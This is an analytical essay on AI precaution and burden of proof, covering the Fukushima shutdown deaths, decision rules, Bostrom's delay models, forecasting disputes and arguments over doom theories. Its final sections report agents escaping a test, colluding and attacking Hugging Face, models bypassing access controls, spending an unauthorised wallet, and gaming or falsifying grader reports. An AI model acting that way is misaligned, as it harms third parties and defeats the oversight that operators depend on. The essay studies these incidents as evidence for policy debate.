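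The most direct evidence on deaths comes from Japan, where nuclear power production stopped completely within 14 months of the Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) examines what happened when power companies switched to imported fossil fuels. Electricity prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region but by only about 15% in regions that had hardly used nuclear power. The government had to approve each increase, and the increases came at different times in different places, which let the researchers separate the effect of prices from nationwide changes such as the effort to save energy after the earthquake.

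Neidell and colleagues compared monthly deaths in 21 Japanese cities from 2007 to 2014. After electricity prices rose, households used less electricity, especially in winter, and very cold weather killed more people. They estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014. The cities contain 28% of Japan's population, so scaling the estimate to the whole country gives more than 4,500 deaths. For comparison, they cite a projection that radiation from the Fukushima accident will eventually kill 130 people.

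An earlier version of the study, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), also mentioned an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and concluded that the decision to stop nuclear production had done more harm than good. The comparison does not quite support this, because the radiation and evacuation deaths came from an accident that had already happened. The shutdown could only prevent another one. If a second accident would also have killed about 1,360 people, the shutdown would have saved lives overall only by preventing more than three such accidents in four years, which is very unlikely. If it would have killed 100,000, a 4.5% chance of it over those years would have been enough to justify the shutdown. The study is therefore strong evidence against the shutdown if Fukushima was typical of what could go wrong, but much weaker evidence about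 precautions against far worse disasters.

How a government carries out a precaution also affects how many people die. Japan's campaigns to save electricity set different targets in different regions. He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, used these differences to show that the campaigns increased mortality, particularly on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. The study estimated 7,710 premature deaths a year, most of them among the elderly, according to the news site Context. Most of the reduction in electricity use came from public appeals and other non-financial incentives, so the government could probably have prevented some of these deaths without restarting a reactor, for instance by urging older people to keep their air conditioning on.

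Germany also closed nuclear plants after Fukushima and replaced them mostly with coal. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reports a study by economists at three American universities, who attributed the deaths to air pollution and estimated the phase-out's total cost at $12.2 billion a year.

In Japan and Germany, governments withdrew something that people were already using, and the substitute was worse. Withdrawing an AI system that hospitals relied on could do similar damage. Withholding a system that does not exist yet is more like delaying a drug, except that a drug's maker usually has trial results. Nobody can test today whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would cure ageing, so the claim that delay will cause deaths is as hard to test as the claim that going ahead will.

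### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

One way to choose between two dangerous options is maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires only a ranking of outcomes, not their probabilities, but it is far too cautious as a general rule. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Someone following maximin takes the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if the outcome of 5 is very unlikely.

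The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is nevertheless reasonable under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin excludes have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

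Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. People buy it because the premium is small and the loss they fear would ruin them.

Frontier AI meets the condition about probabilities only in part. The condition largely holds for catastrophe from a misaligned superintelligence, because estimates rest on judgement and informed people disagree widely. For AI help with biological weapons, experiments have at least narrowed the range of estimates. The philosopher Greg Bognar argues that maximin is unnecessary even without probabilities, since people can treat every outcome as equally likely and choose the option with the best average. But the answer then depends on how they list the outcomes. If they list "safe" and "catastrophic", the chance of catastrophe is one in two. If they split "safe" into "useful" and "useless", it drops to one in three, even though they have learned nothing new about the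 risk.

Human extinction is clearly unacceptable, but the cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable outcome. Whether it does depends on what people give up. Forgoing one particular model would leave life much as it is, but Bostrom argues that without superintelligence, 170,000 people will keep dying every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and humanity will stay exposed to other existential risks. Most people tolerate ordinary mortality, in the sense that they would not risk everyone's life to end it. Bostrom would reply that everyone's life is already at risk, though the deaths are spread over a longer time.

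The credibility condition is easier to meet for some AI threats than for others. The weapons-planning experiment with Opus 4 probably meets it for biological misuse, at least well enough to justify extra safeguards. No comparable experiment exists for superintelligence, and people disagree about what could substitute for one.

### How much does playing safe cost?

The remaining condition, that people lose little by being cautious, causes most of the disagreement. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads it as a claim that some outcomes are too bad for any gain to outweigh. Many people would accept this about extinction, but those who expect AI to bring enormous medical and economic benefits often would not. They can point out that nobody applies the idea to their own life, since people accept a small risk of death when they drive to a restaurant.

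Bostrom gives the most detailed version of their argument. His simplest model assumes that without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, they have 1,400 years, which is roughly the life expectancy of someone whose risk of dying always stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once.

| Remaining years of life | Superintelligence is safe | Superintelligence is catastrophic |
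|---|---|---|
| Build it | 1,400 | 0 |
| Never build it | 40 | 40 |

Someone following maximin never builds it, because 40 years is better than none. A related rule, minimax regret, favours building. Regret is the difference between what people get and the best they could have got in the circumstances, and the rule is to keep the greatest possible regret as small as possible. That regret is 40 years if they build and 1,360 if they don't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a dispute over which rule better expresses precaution. Some authors prefer minimax regret because it takes account of lost benefits, while the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that being cautious means avoiding the worst case. Both rules ignore probability. Even at a 99% chance of catastrophe, minimax regret favours building, although this cuts life expectancy from 40 years to 14.

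Bostrom finds that building superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 97%. This result depends heavily on his assumption that life expectancy with superintelligence would be 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, his formula would give a limit of 33%.

The choice between building now and never building is artificial. Bostrom's more useful models weigh the deaths that occur while people wait against the safety gained by waiting. His formula implies that people should wait until the risk falls to a certain level, which depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk, and then launch. The table gives values calculated from the formula.

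| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting isn't worthwhile if safety research achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if it works very quickly. The longest waits are justified when research progresses at a rate between these extremes. Even in a model that counts only the interests of people alive today, a high initial risk can justify several years of delay, provided that researchers use them well.

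The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Its formula turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of one person in 40 each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or fewer than one person in 100. At that lower rate, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people should launch once the risk is below about 6% instead of 19%, and the best wait grows from 8 months to about 11 years. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older, but still much longer than 8 months.

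Counting future generations lengthens the wait further. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the danger of AI against other risks to humanity's survival that build up in the meantime. In that model, as Bostrom summarises it, people should wait until the yearly gain in safety is no larger than the yearly background risk. If other causes have a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying humanity each year, and the AI risk is the same as before, the best wait is about 29 years, when the AI risk has dropped to about 1%. Most of the disagreement about delay can therefore come from how much people value lives that have not begun, even if they agree on how dangerous AI is.

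People who value the near future more than the distant future should wait longer, as should those who wouldn't risk the life they have for a chance at a much longer one. The old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy, and Bostrom thinks the best wait is shorter if the worst off are given priority.

Bostrom also argues that the timing of a pause matters more than its length. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the dangerous system itself, so he recommends moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. This is plausible, but it depends on the system being safe to study and its tests being informative. In his model of safety testing, a system with a 50% risk of causing catastrophe fails half of its tests, but a system that can recognise tests and has a reason to look harmless might pass them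 all.

Bostrom does not present this as a complete case for speed. In a discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not defend its focus on existing people as the correct moral view, but considers it worth exploring as part of a more complex view.

So Gardiner's condition about small losses holds for some precautions and not for others. Extra safeguards on Opus 4 sacrifice little. Someone who cares equally about future generations would also consider a delay of a few years a small loss, but someone with a terminal illness who expects a cure would not. A permanent ban would be a large loss on both views if safe superintelligence is possible, because future generations would miss its benefits as well.

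Sunstein's own later proposal, in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), fits this pattern. It is a precautionary principle limited to catastrophes. Regulators should take very unlikely catastrophes seriously in proportion to the harm they would do, and may pay for an extra margin of safety, much as people pay for insurance. They may use maximin when they cannot assign probabilities at all. In every case they should weigh the precaution's cost and the new risks it creates. The ASL-3 safeguards would pass this test easily. A long moratorium might pass it, but its supporters would first have to address Bostrom's list.

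### Must supporters of a delay show that it is safe?

If developers must show that their systems are safe, it may seem fair that people who want to delay those systems should have to show that the delay is safe. A moratorium has consequences even when its motive is caution, as closing reactors did for the people of Japan. Patients who would rather take the risk have not agreed to the delay either.

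Steel's version of the precautionary principle makes this argument precise. Steel requires every precaution to be consistent, meaning that the same version of the principle must not also recommend against it. A rule against anything that could conceivably cause a global catastrophe would forbid superintelligence, but it would also forbid a worldwide ban on superintelligence, since enforcing the ban could conceivably produce a global tyranny. Steel would raise the knowledge condition, which sets how much evidence of harm the rule requires, just far enough that the rule no longer forbids the precaution it recommends. Supporters of a ban would then need better evidence for an AI catastrophe than their opponents have for a catastrophe caused by the ban. Steel also requires efficiency, which means choosing the least burdensome of the consistent precautions. A company that could make a model acceptably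 safe with filters would have no reason to withhold it.

Delays also tend to last. Japan did not restart a reactor under its new safety rules until August 2015, more than four years after the Fukushima accident. Bostrom describes how a short pause in AI could become permanent without anyone intending it, because each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge may be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer.

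The best argument on the other side is that requiring supporters of a delay to show it is safe before it begins would in practice put the burden of proof on critics of AI development, even though the rule seems to treat both sides equally. The supporters usually couldn't show this, because the effects of a pause on geopolitics or hardware are as hard to test as the effects of superintelligence, so developers would go ahead by default.

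Extinction is permanent, but governments can end most delays if they prove harmful, and people will have learned something in the meantime. In the economist Alan Randall's version of the precautionary principle, the more likely a remedy is to produce new evidence about the threat, the less evidence is needed to justify using it. A pause would therefore need less evidence to justify it if researchers used the time to test the system than if they simply waited.

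Some philosophers add that governments have a stronger duty not to cause harm than to provide benefits, so they should worry more about approving a deadly system than about forgoing a useful one. This is the weakest argument for treating delay leniently. It fits a system that has never helped anyone, but the deaths of people in cold Japanese homes are hard to describe as a forgone benefit.

The arguments about irreversibility and default outcomes are strong enough that supporters of a short delay should not have to prove that the delay is safe. These arguments weaken as a delay grows longer and harder to end. When a leading developer holds back its own model for three months, the pause ends once competitors catch up, and the developer owes the public little explanation. Supporters of a national moratorium should be able to explain what researchers will do with the time and why the work won't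 simply move abroad. A worldwide prohibition needs the strongest case, because no country would be left where people could observe the benefits the world was missing. Toby Ord's proposed moratorium would need to meet this standard, so its supporters should specify in advance what evidence would be compelling enough to lift it. Otherwise they are asking for a permanent ban, which is much harder to justify.

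## Would this rule give force to any catastrophe someone can imagine?

If developers lose whenever they cannot rule out a catastrophe, it seems that a critic can win just by imagining one. For example, nobody can prove that a new chatbot will not attract hostile aliens. Opponents of putting the burden on developers raise four versions of this objection. They argue that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can justify almost any restriction, and that critics can invent scenarios faster than developers can answer them. They also argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people reject, and that a theory of doom that fits every possible observation gains no support from any of them.

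### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they think God's existence is very unlikely, because belief might bring infinite happiness. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, outweighs every finite loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than twenty years, devised a version without infinities called Pascal's mugging, which Bostrom later retold. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to bring you something far more valuable tomorrow. You put the chance that he will keep his word at one in a trillion. He then promises something worth ten trillion times as much as the wallet, and by multiplication you should hand the wallet over.

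The rule of withholding a system when *p* > *B*/(*B* + *L*) has the same weakness. If a false alarm costs the equivalent of 8 million lives, counting 100 trillion future people as well as those alive today lowers the threshold from about 0.1% to about 1 in 12.5 million. At that level, a regulator would have to consider some very strange scenarios.

But an extreme scenario should carry weight only if there is some reason to think it more likely than its opposite. Multiplying a tiny probability by a huge harm supports refusing the mugger just as well as obeying him, because another stranger might punish everyone who hands over a wallet. Similarly, a chatbot that attracts hostile aliens is about as plausible as one that scares them off, so the two possibilities together give no reason to withhold a chatbot.

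Worry about AI would be a case of Pascal's mugging if the probability of catastrophe were one in a trillion, but at 1% it would be more like fire insurance. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare some arguments about AI to Pascal's wager in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay for their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They accept that these arguments don't need infinite stakes, because if billions of people could die, even a 1% risk would seem to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. Their main objection is that nobody has good grounds for the 1% estimate.

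### Where the probabilities come from

Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. Readers would ask for their evidence, because a number alone is not a reason to believe a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor think people forget this when the forecast is about AI.

A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to how often similar things have happened, as car insurers do, but nothing similar enough to human extinction by AI has ever happened. A forecaster can also derive a probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for large asteroid impacts because they have recorded thousands of small ones and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate from them. AI risk depends on technical progress and politics, for which no comparable theory exists. That leaves personal judgement, which differs enormously from person to person.

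The best evidence of this comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. It brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. They debated for months, with payments for persuading one another, and few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor report these estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

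| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' upper quartile is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile. Both medians are above 0.1%, but they cover everything developers might build this century, so a regulator cannot use them to determine whether one particular model is above the threshold.

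Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record may not make up for a forecaster's inability to explain an estimate. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and ordinary scoring hardly penalizes people who overstate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability, and the other does too, except that she never goes below 1%. That minimum affects only about one question in 100, and even then the expected difference in score is tiny compared with the effect of luck. If the minimum is *ε*, the number of forecasts needed to be 95% sure that the better forecaster has the better score grows roughly as 1/*ε*⁴ under the logarithmic scoring rule. With *ε* at 1%, that is about a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, the number grows roughly as 1/*ε*⁶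 and is about a trillion.

These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and by my calculation about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Worse exaggeration is even easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and is right, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens. A tournament with enough questions about rare events could therefore expose people who habitually exaggerate. It would not show who is right about AI, because someone might judge the risk of bank failures and earthquakes well and the risk from AI badly.

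Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to someone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has an incentive to give a higher estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk. But they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should have to justify their estimates, which puts the burden of proof on the critics of AI.

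If governments use any of these numbers, Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer the superforecasters'. Newer evidence weakens the case for that preference a little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with experts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that they did equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that models reached on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, while the experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. But forecasters who underestimate how quickly models improve at mathematics could still be right that AI will not kill everyone.

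The Forecasting Research Institute has since put similar questions to a newer panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population, along with smaller harms and losses from cybercrime. The questions about smaller harms should be especially useful, because forecasters can use them to build a track record on AI risk long before anyone could settle the question about extinction.

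### Uncertainty counts against reassurance too

Governments have often acted on risks that nobody could measure precisely. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) gives climate change, pandemics and genetic modification as examples. Tokson, a law professor, thinks that much existing law would be invalid if the state could never act on beliefs that reasonable people reject. He accepts that a regulation might be unjustified because its uncertain costs outweigh its uncertain benefits, but he argues that uncertainty alone is no reason to do nothing. Where a catastrophe is possible, he recommends maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

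Tokson also thinks forecasters have more evidence than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. They can split the risk into parts, estimate each part from precedents and multiply the results. AI already beats people at chess and Go, which bears on whether it will become superhuman more generally. Existing models sometimes pursue goals that their developers did not intend. Humans have driven other species extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate, which suggests what might happen to a species that meets a more capable one.

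Splitting up the risk this way lets people see which part they disagree about and look for evidence on it, but it doesn't necessarily make the disagreement smaller. If each of three parts could reasonably be anywhere from 10% to 90%, their product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%. The precedents also need interpretation, since nobody trained humans to look after other species.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected more simply that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently call restrictions unnecessary either. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor do call them unnecessary, and add that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. They want policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to meet that standard if the risk is high.

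The arithmetic alone would give force to any frightening claim. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the experts' median of 3% is correct and a 90% chance that there is no risk at all. Their overall estimate should be 0.3%. To get below 0.1%, they would have to be about 97% sure that the experts were wrong. Price made a similar demand of the editors of *Nature*. But the same calculation applies to a sect that is certain the world will end this year. Someone who gives the sect a 1% chance of being right gets an even higher estimate. The weight a warning deserves must therefore depend on the reasons behind it, not on how high its estimate is.

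The principle about freedom also applies to a government that leaves AI unrestricted. Reasonable people reject the belief that AI is safe enough, and a government that acts on that belief lets companies expose everyone else to the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a government needs a better justification for forbidding something than for leaving it alone. That seems right when people risk mainly their own lives, but much less so when they risk everyone's. Their argument is stronger when applied to the people a restriction would hurt. In their example, a government limits "open" models, which anyone can download and modify. The companies and researchers who would lose access deserve a better explanation than somebody's guess that the risk is 10%.

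### Theories that fit every observation

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the best-known case for doom makes no testable predictions. They run Mechanize, a company that builds AI tools, so they have a stake in the answer. They are criticizing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book argues that training methods like today's would give a superintelligence strange preferences that nobody chose, and that it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

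Barnett and colleagues ask what the theory predicts about earlier systems, since it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from a superintelligence. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals because developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues point out that a co-worker's home-made cookies might similarly be part of a plot to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

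An observation supports a theory only if it is more likely under that theory than under the alternatives. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding dangerous goals, and expects such a model to be exactly as polite as a harmless one. After a million polite conversations, their estimate should still be 10%, so it is only as sound as it was at the start. People can make a sensible starting estimate of whether a colleague's cookies are poisoned because they have eaten many such cookies and hardly any were, but nobody has a similar record for superintelligence.

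Some readers thought the essay by Barnett and colleagues gave too much weight to experiments. One argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that logical arguments are evidence too. If a person can already work out how an AI might fake good behaviour during training, that is a reason to fear that a much more capable AI will do it, even if today's models can't. This is a fair point, though the strength of a logical argument depends on its premises.

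Barnett and colleagues dispute one of the premises, Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of training to evolution, which selected people for having children and produced people who use contraception. Evolution acts only on genes, which contain none of what a person learns during their life. Training adjusts every connection in an AI's network, so Barnett and colleagues expect it to shape the AI's motives much more precisely, as upbringing shapes a child's. This objection is better than the charge of unfalsifiability because researchers can test it by checking how well a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations matches what its developers intended.

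The theory that developers make AI safe by releasing it, finding problems and fixing them also needs scrutiny. Its supporters can count it as a success if a model misbehaves and the developer fixes it, or if the model never misbehaves. Only a problem that nobody could fix would clearly refute the theory, and by then it might be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

### Must alignment work on the first critical try?

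Barnett and colleagues quote Yudkowsky and Soares on why decisive tests are so hard to find. In their account, an AI is at first too weak to kill everyone or to resist when people change its goals, but past some point it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only on the weaker AI, but the ideas have to work on the stronger one the first time.

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp divide. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful to shut down easily but far from able to take over the world. They expect AI to spend time in that middle range, where it could resist control only in some situations and people could learn from its failures. They cite the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which OpenAI achieved by fixing problems in successive versions.

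Gradual progress helps only if the early failures resemble the later ones. A bank can give a clerk control of larger and larger sums, but if he never steals ten pounds, it learns little about whether he would steal ten million. If he is foolish enough to steal the ten, it learns a great deal. The first-try argument is therefore most convincing for an AI that waits for the right moment to misbehave and least convincing for one that misbehaves clumsily at every chance.

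In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it responded by tightening its security, extending its monitoring and pausing some of its training. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to learn this way, by responding to visible failures.

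The same account shows how easily developers can miss the chance. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents sending unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not realise what those messages meant and restarted the tests. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20.

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in an independent investigation of the attack, doubts that later warnings will be as clear. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, though they probably could have. If more capable agents do hide, developers may learn less from the middle range just as the stakes rise.

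### Survival stories

Moving the burden of proof to developers doesn't change any of these probabilities, though it may prompt someone to produce new evidence.

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) nevertheless suggest a different starting point. They begin with an argument that has two premises: AI will keep improving until it is extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that one of these premises is false. Each "survival story" describes a way one could be false: technical obstacles stop AI from becoming so powerful, people ban it, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or people can reliably detect and stop any AI that tries. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks one advantage of this approach is that it puts the burden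 of proof on those who are confident of survival.

Asking people for a survival story makes them explain themselves, but it doesn't make survival any less likely. Suppose there are four such stories, and each has a 50% chance of coming true if the ones before it fail. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, and the probability of that is 1 in 16, or about 6%. A "doom story" has to meet four conditions too: AI becomes extremely powerful, nobody bans it, its goals are dangerous, and nobody can stop it. Under the same assumptions, the probability of doom is again 1 in 16, though which story people are asked for first might affect how worried they feel.

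To be 99.9% sure of survival, a person needs to give each story only about an 82% chance of coming true if the earlier ones fail. But these chances are hard to estimate separately, because a government too disorganised to ban dangerous AI might also be bad at detecting it.

The risk also depends on the period considered. Svarc notes in *Defending Alignment* that the argument covers the next few thousand years. An annual risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 26% over 3,000 years, so someone can be confident that a catastrophe won't happen this decade but far less confident about the whole period. A regulator deciding on a release mainly needs to know how much risk that release adds.

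The stories are more useful for examining a developer's safety claim. A company about to release an extremely powerful AI cannot rely on technical obstacles or a ban, because the release would mean that both had failed. It has to argue that its system has acceptable goals or that people can reliably stop it.

### What should a critic have to show?

A burden that shifts only after a triggering case makes the critic do some work first. The objections and replies above, together with the versions of the precautionary principle, suggest five tests for such a case:

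- **Mechanism.** The critic explains, step by step, how a particular activity could lead to the catastrophe.
- **Consistency with known evidence.** Nothing that people already know makes one of the steps very unlikely. This is close to Gardiner's condition that only credible threats should count.
- **Informed support.** People with relevant knowledge take the danger seriously after examining it. Their support counts for more if they would gain from going ahead.
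- **Intermediate predictions.** The theory predicts something that people can check before the catastrophe, as Barnett and colleagues demand.
- **No equally good opposite story.** The restriction is not about as likely to cause a similar catastrophe as to prevent one. Steel's rule that a precaution must not forbid itself has the same purpose.

A critic should have to pass the tests of mechanism, consistency and the opposite story. Passing the other two should strengthen a case but not be required, because the first scientist to notice a real danger has no supporters yet, and some dangers give little warning.

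These tests also limit how many scenarios a developer must answer. If a critic wrote one scenario every working day, and each took three engineers a month to answer, answering them all would take about 60 engineers. But most invented scenarios fail the first test, and the rest often share a mechanism, so one answer can cover many of them. For example, a developer that shows its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen has answered every scenario that depends on the model doing so.

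The tests can also miss a real danger. Vredenburgh points out that a single release usually adds very little risk, even if a long series adds a lot. If each release adds a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, each is well below a 0.1% threshold, but 100 of them together add about 1%. According to Vredenburgh, the precautionary principle doesn't specify whether to count one release or all of them. Critics should therefore be able to make a case against a whole line of development, and the developer should then have to say how much risk the line adds and who will stop it.

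The table applies the tests to four possible catastrophes.

| | Mechanism | Fits known evidence | Informed support | Intermediate predictions | Equally good opposite story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien invasion | None that involves an AI developer | Nothing rules it out | Hardly any | None | Yes: aliens might help us |
| Black holes from a particle collider | Yes | No | Hardly any | Yes | No |
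| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Yes, as far as biologists know | Strong | Yes | No |
| Misaligned superhuman AI | Yes, with disputed steps | Disputed | Substantial but divided | Some | Perhaps, for a ban; no, for safeguards |

The alien invasion does not qualify under the rule because nothing connects it to what a developer does. The collider disaster has a possible mechanism, since some speculative theories allow a collider to create tiny black holes. But the evidence is against it, because nature has long produced collisions at least as violent without destroying the Earth. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made, would consist of mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Some of the biologists who have warned about them had hoped to create them, and researchers can test parts of the argument on harmless mirror-image molecules.

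Misaligned superhuman AI is harder to judge. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, set out the usual mechanism. Under certain assumptions, an advanced AI would probably seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and it might get enough to cause a catastrophe. People dispute the assumptions, but no known fact makes them very unlikely. Many experts take the danger seriously, though forecasts differ by a factor of 100. The strength of the opposite story, that precaution itself could do harm, depends on which precaution the critic wants. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go badly has to count against a worldwide ban, but it hardly counts against monitoring an agent or keeping it off the internet during tests.

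That leaves the intermediate predictions, and here the evidence has changed considerably since Barnett and colleagues wrote.

### OpenAI's 19 incidents

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set up a web page to disclose cases of misbehavior by its agents. The page listed 19 cases by mid-October 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The earliest was from January and the latest from October 6, but most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

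In one case, a model got round the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. Its written reasoning repeatedly included doubts about whether this was ethical, but it carried on. In June, another model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used it to make a payment to complete a task, describing the money in its reasoning as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found out in September. In the October case, a model that was supposed to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports.

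People worried about AI have long predicted this kind of behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, describes models that get round their restrictions to finish a task as "the most classic alignment failure of all". The prediction was not trivial, because one might have expected models that understood their instructions to follow them. The wallet and hospital cases support the prediction especially well, because the models considered whether they had permission and went ahead anyway.

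The cases fit a less alarming theory equally well. Forlini cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating. When an automated grader misses a model's cheating, the model gets a good score and becomes more likely to cheat again. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking (getting a high score in an unintended way) as one of the more plausible risks from AI, so they can say that they expected such incidents and that better graders will fix the problem.

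Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the company for the Hugging Face attack. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Khlaaf says that basic engineering practices would have prevented it, and that describing models as having intentions lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. OpenAI's own findings partly support this view. The safeguards that protect its customers were not running during the tests. When the company later ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. Its monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

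But safeguards can support a safety case only if people switch them on. A company that did not switch them on while testing its models' hacking ability has given outsiders a reason to ask for more than its word, whatever the models' motives were.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the list, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and the 19 incidents could have come from a thousand runs or a billion. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which collects cases from several companies, warns that short public descriptions often make an incident hard to interpret. The increase in May and June might reflect worse behaviour, new models or a more thorough search of the records.

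It is even less certain how much we can learn about stronger systems from the incidents. Cotra's interpretation is the most alarming of any investigator's. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group, and about 7% of the transcripts contained commands the agents had disguised. Compared with the simple cheating of six months earlier, the attack felt to Cotra more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

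That judgement depends on extending a trend in the agents' behaviour, and there is little evidence for that trend. The agents were trying to pass a test. None of them is known to have sought power for its own sake, and some refused to take part because they thought the attack unethical. A reader suggested that agents trying very hard to complete a task might find it useful to communicate and hide information, without having any wider aim. This explanation is simpler but not entirely comforting, because in the power-seeking argument, too, an AI seeks power as a means to something else.

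In August 2026, Cotra also predicted that by February 2027 the best agents would probably be capable of running a hidden operation inside an AI company against its wishes. Realistic tests with the company's full safeguards running could provide evidence for or against this. The absence of a known case would not refute it, because the prediction is about what agents could do.

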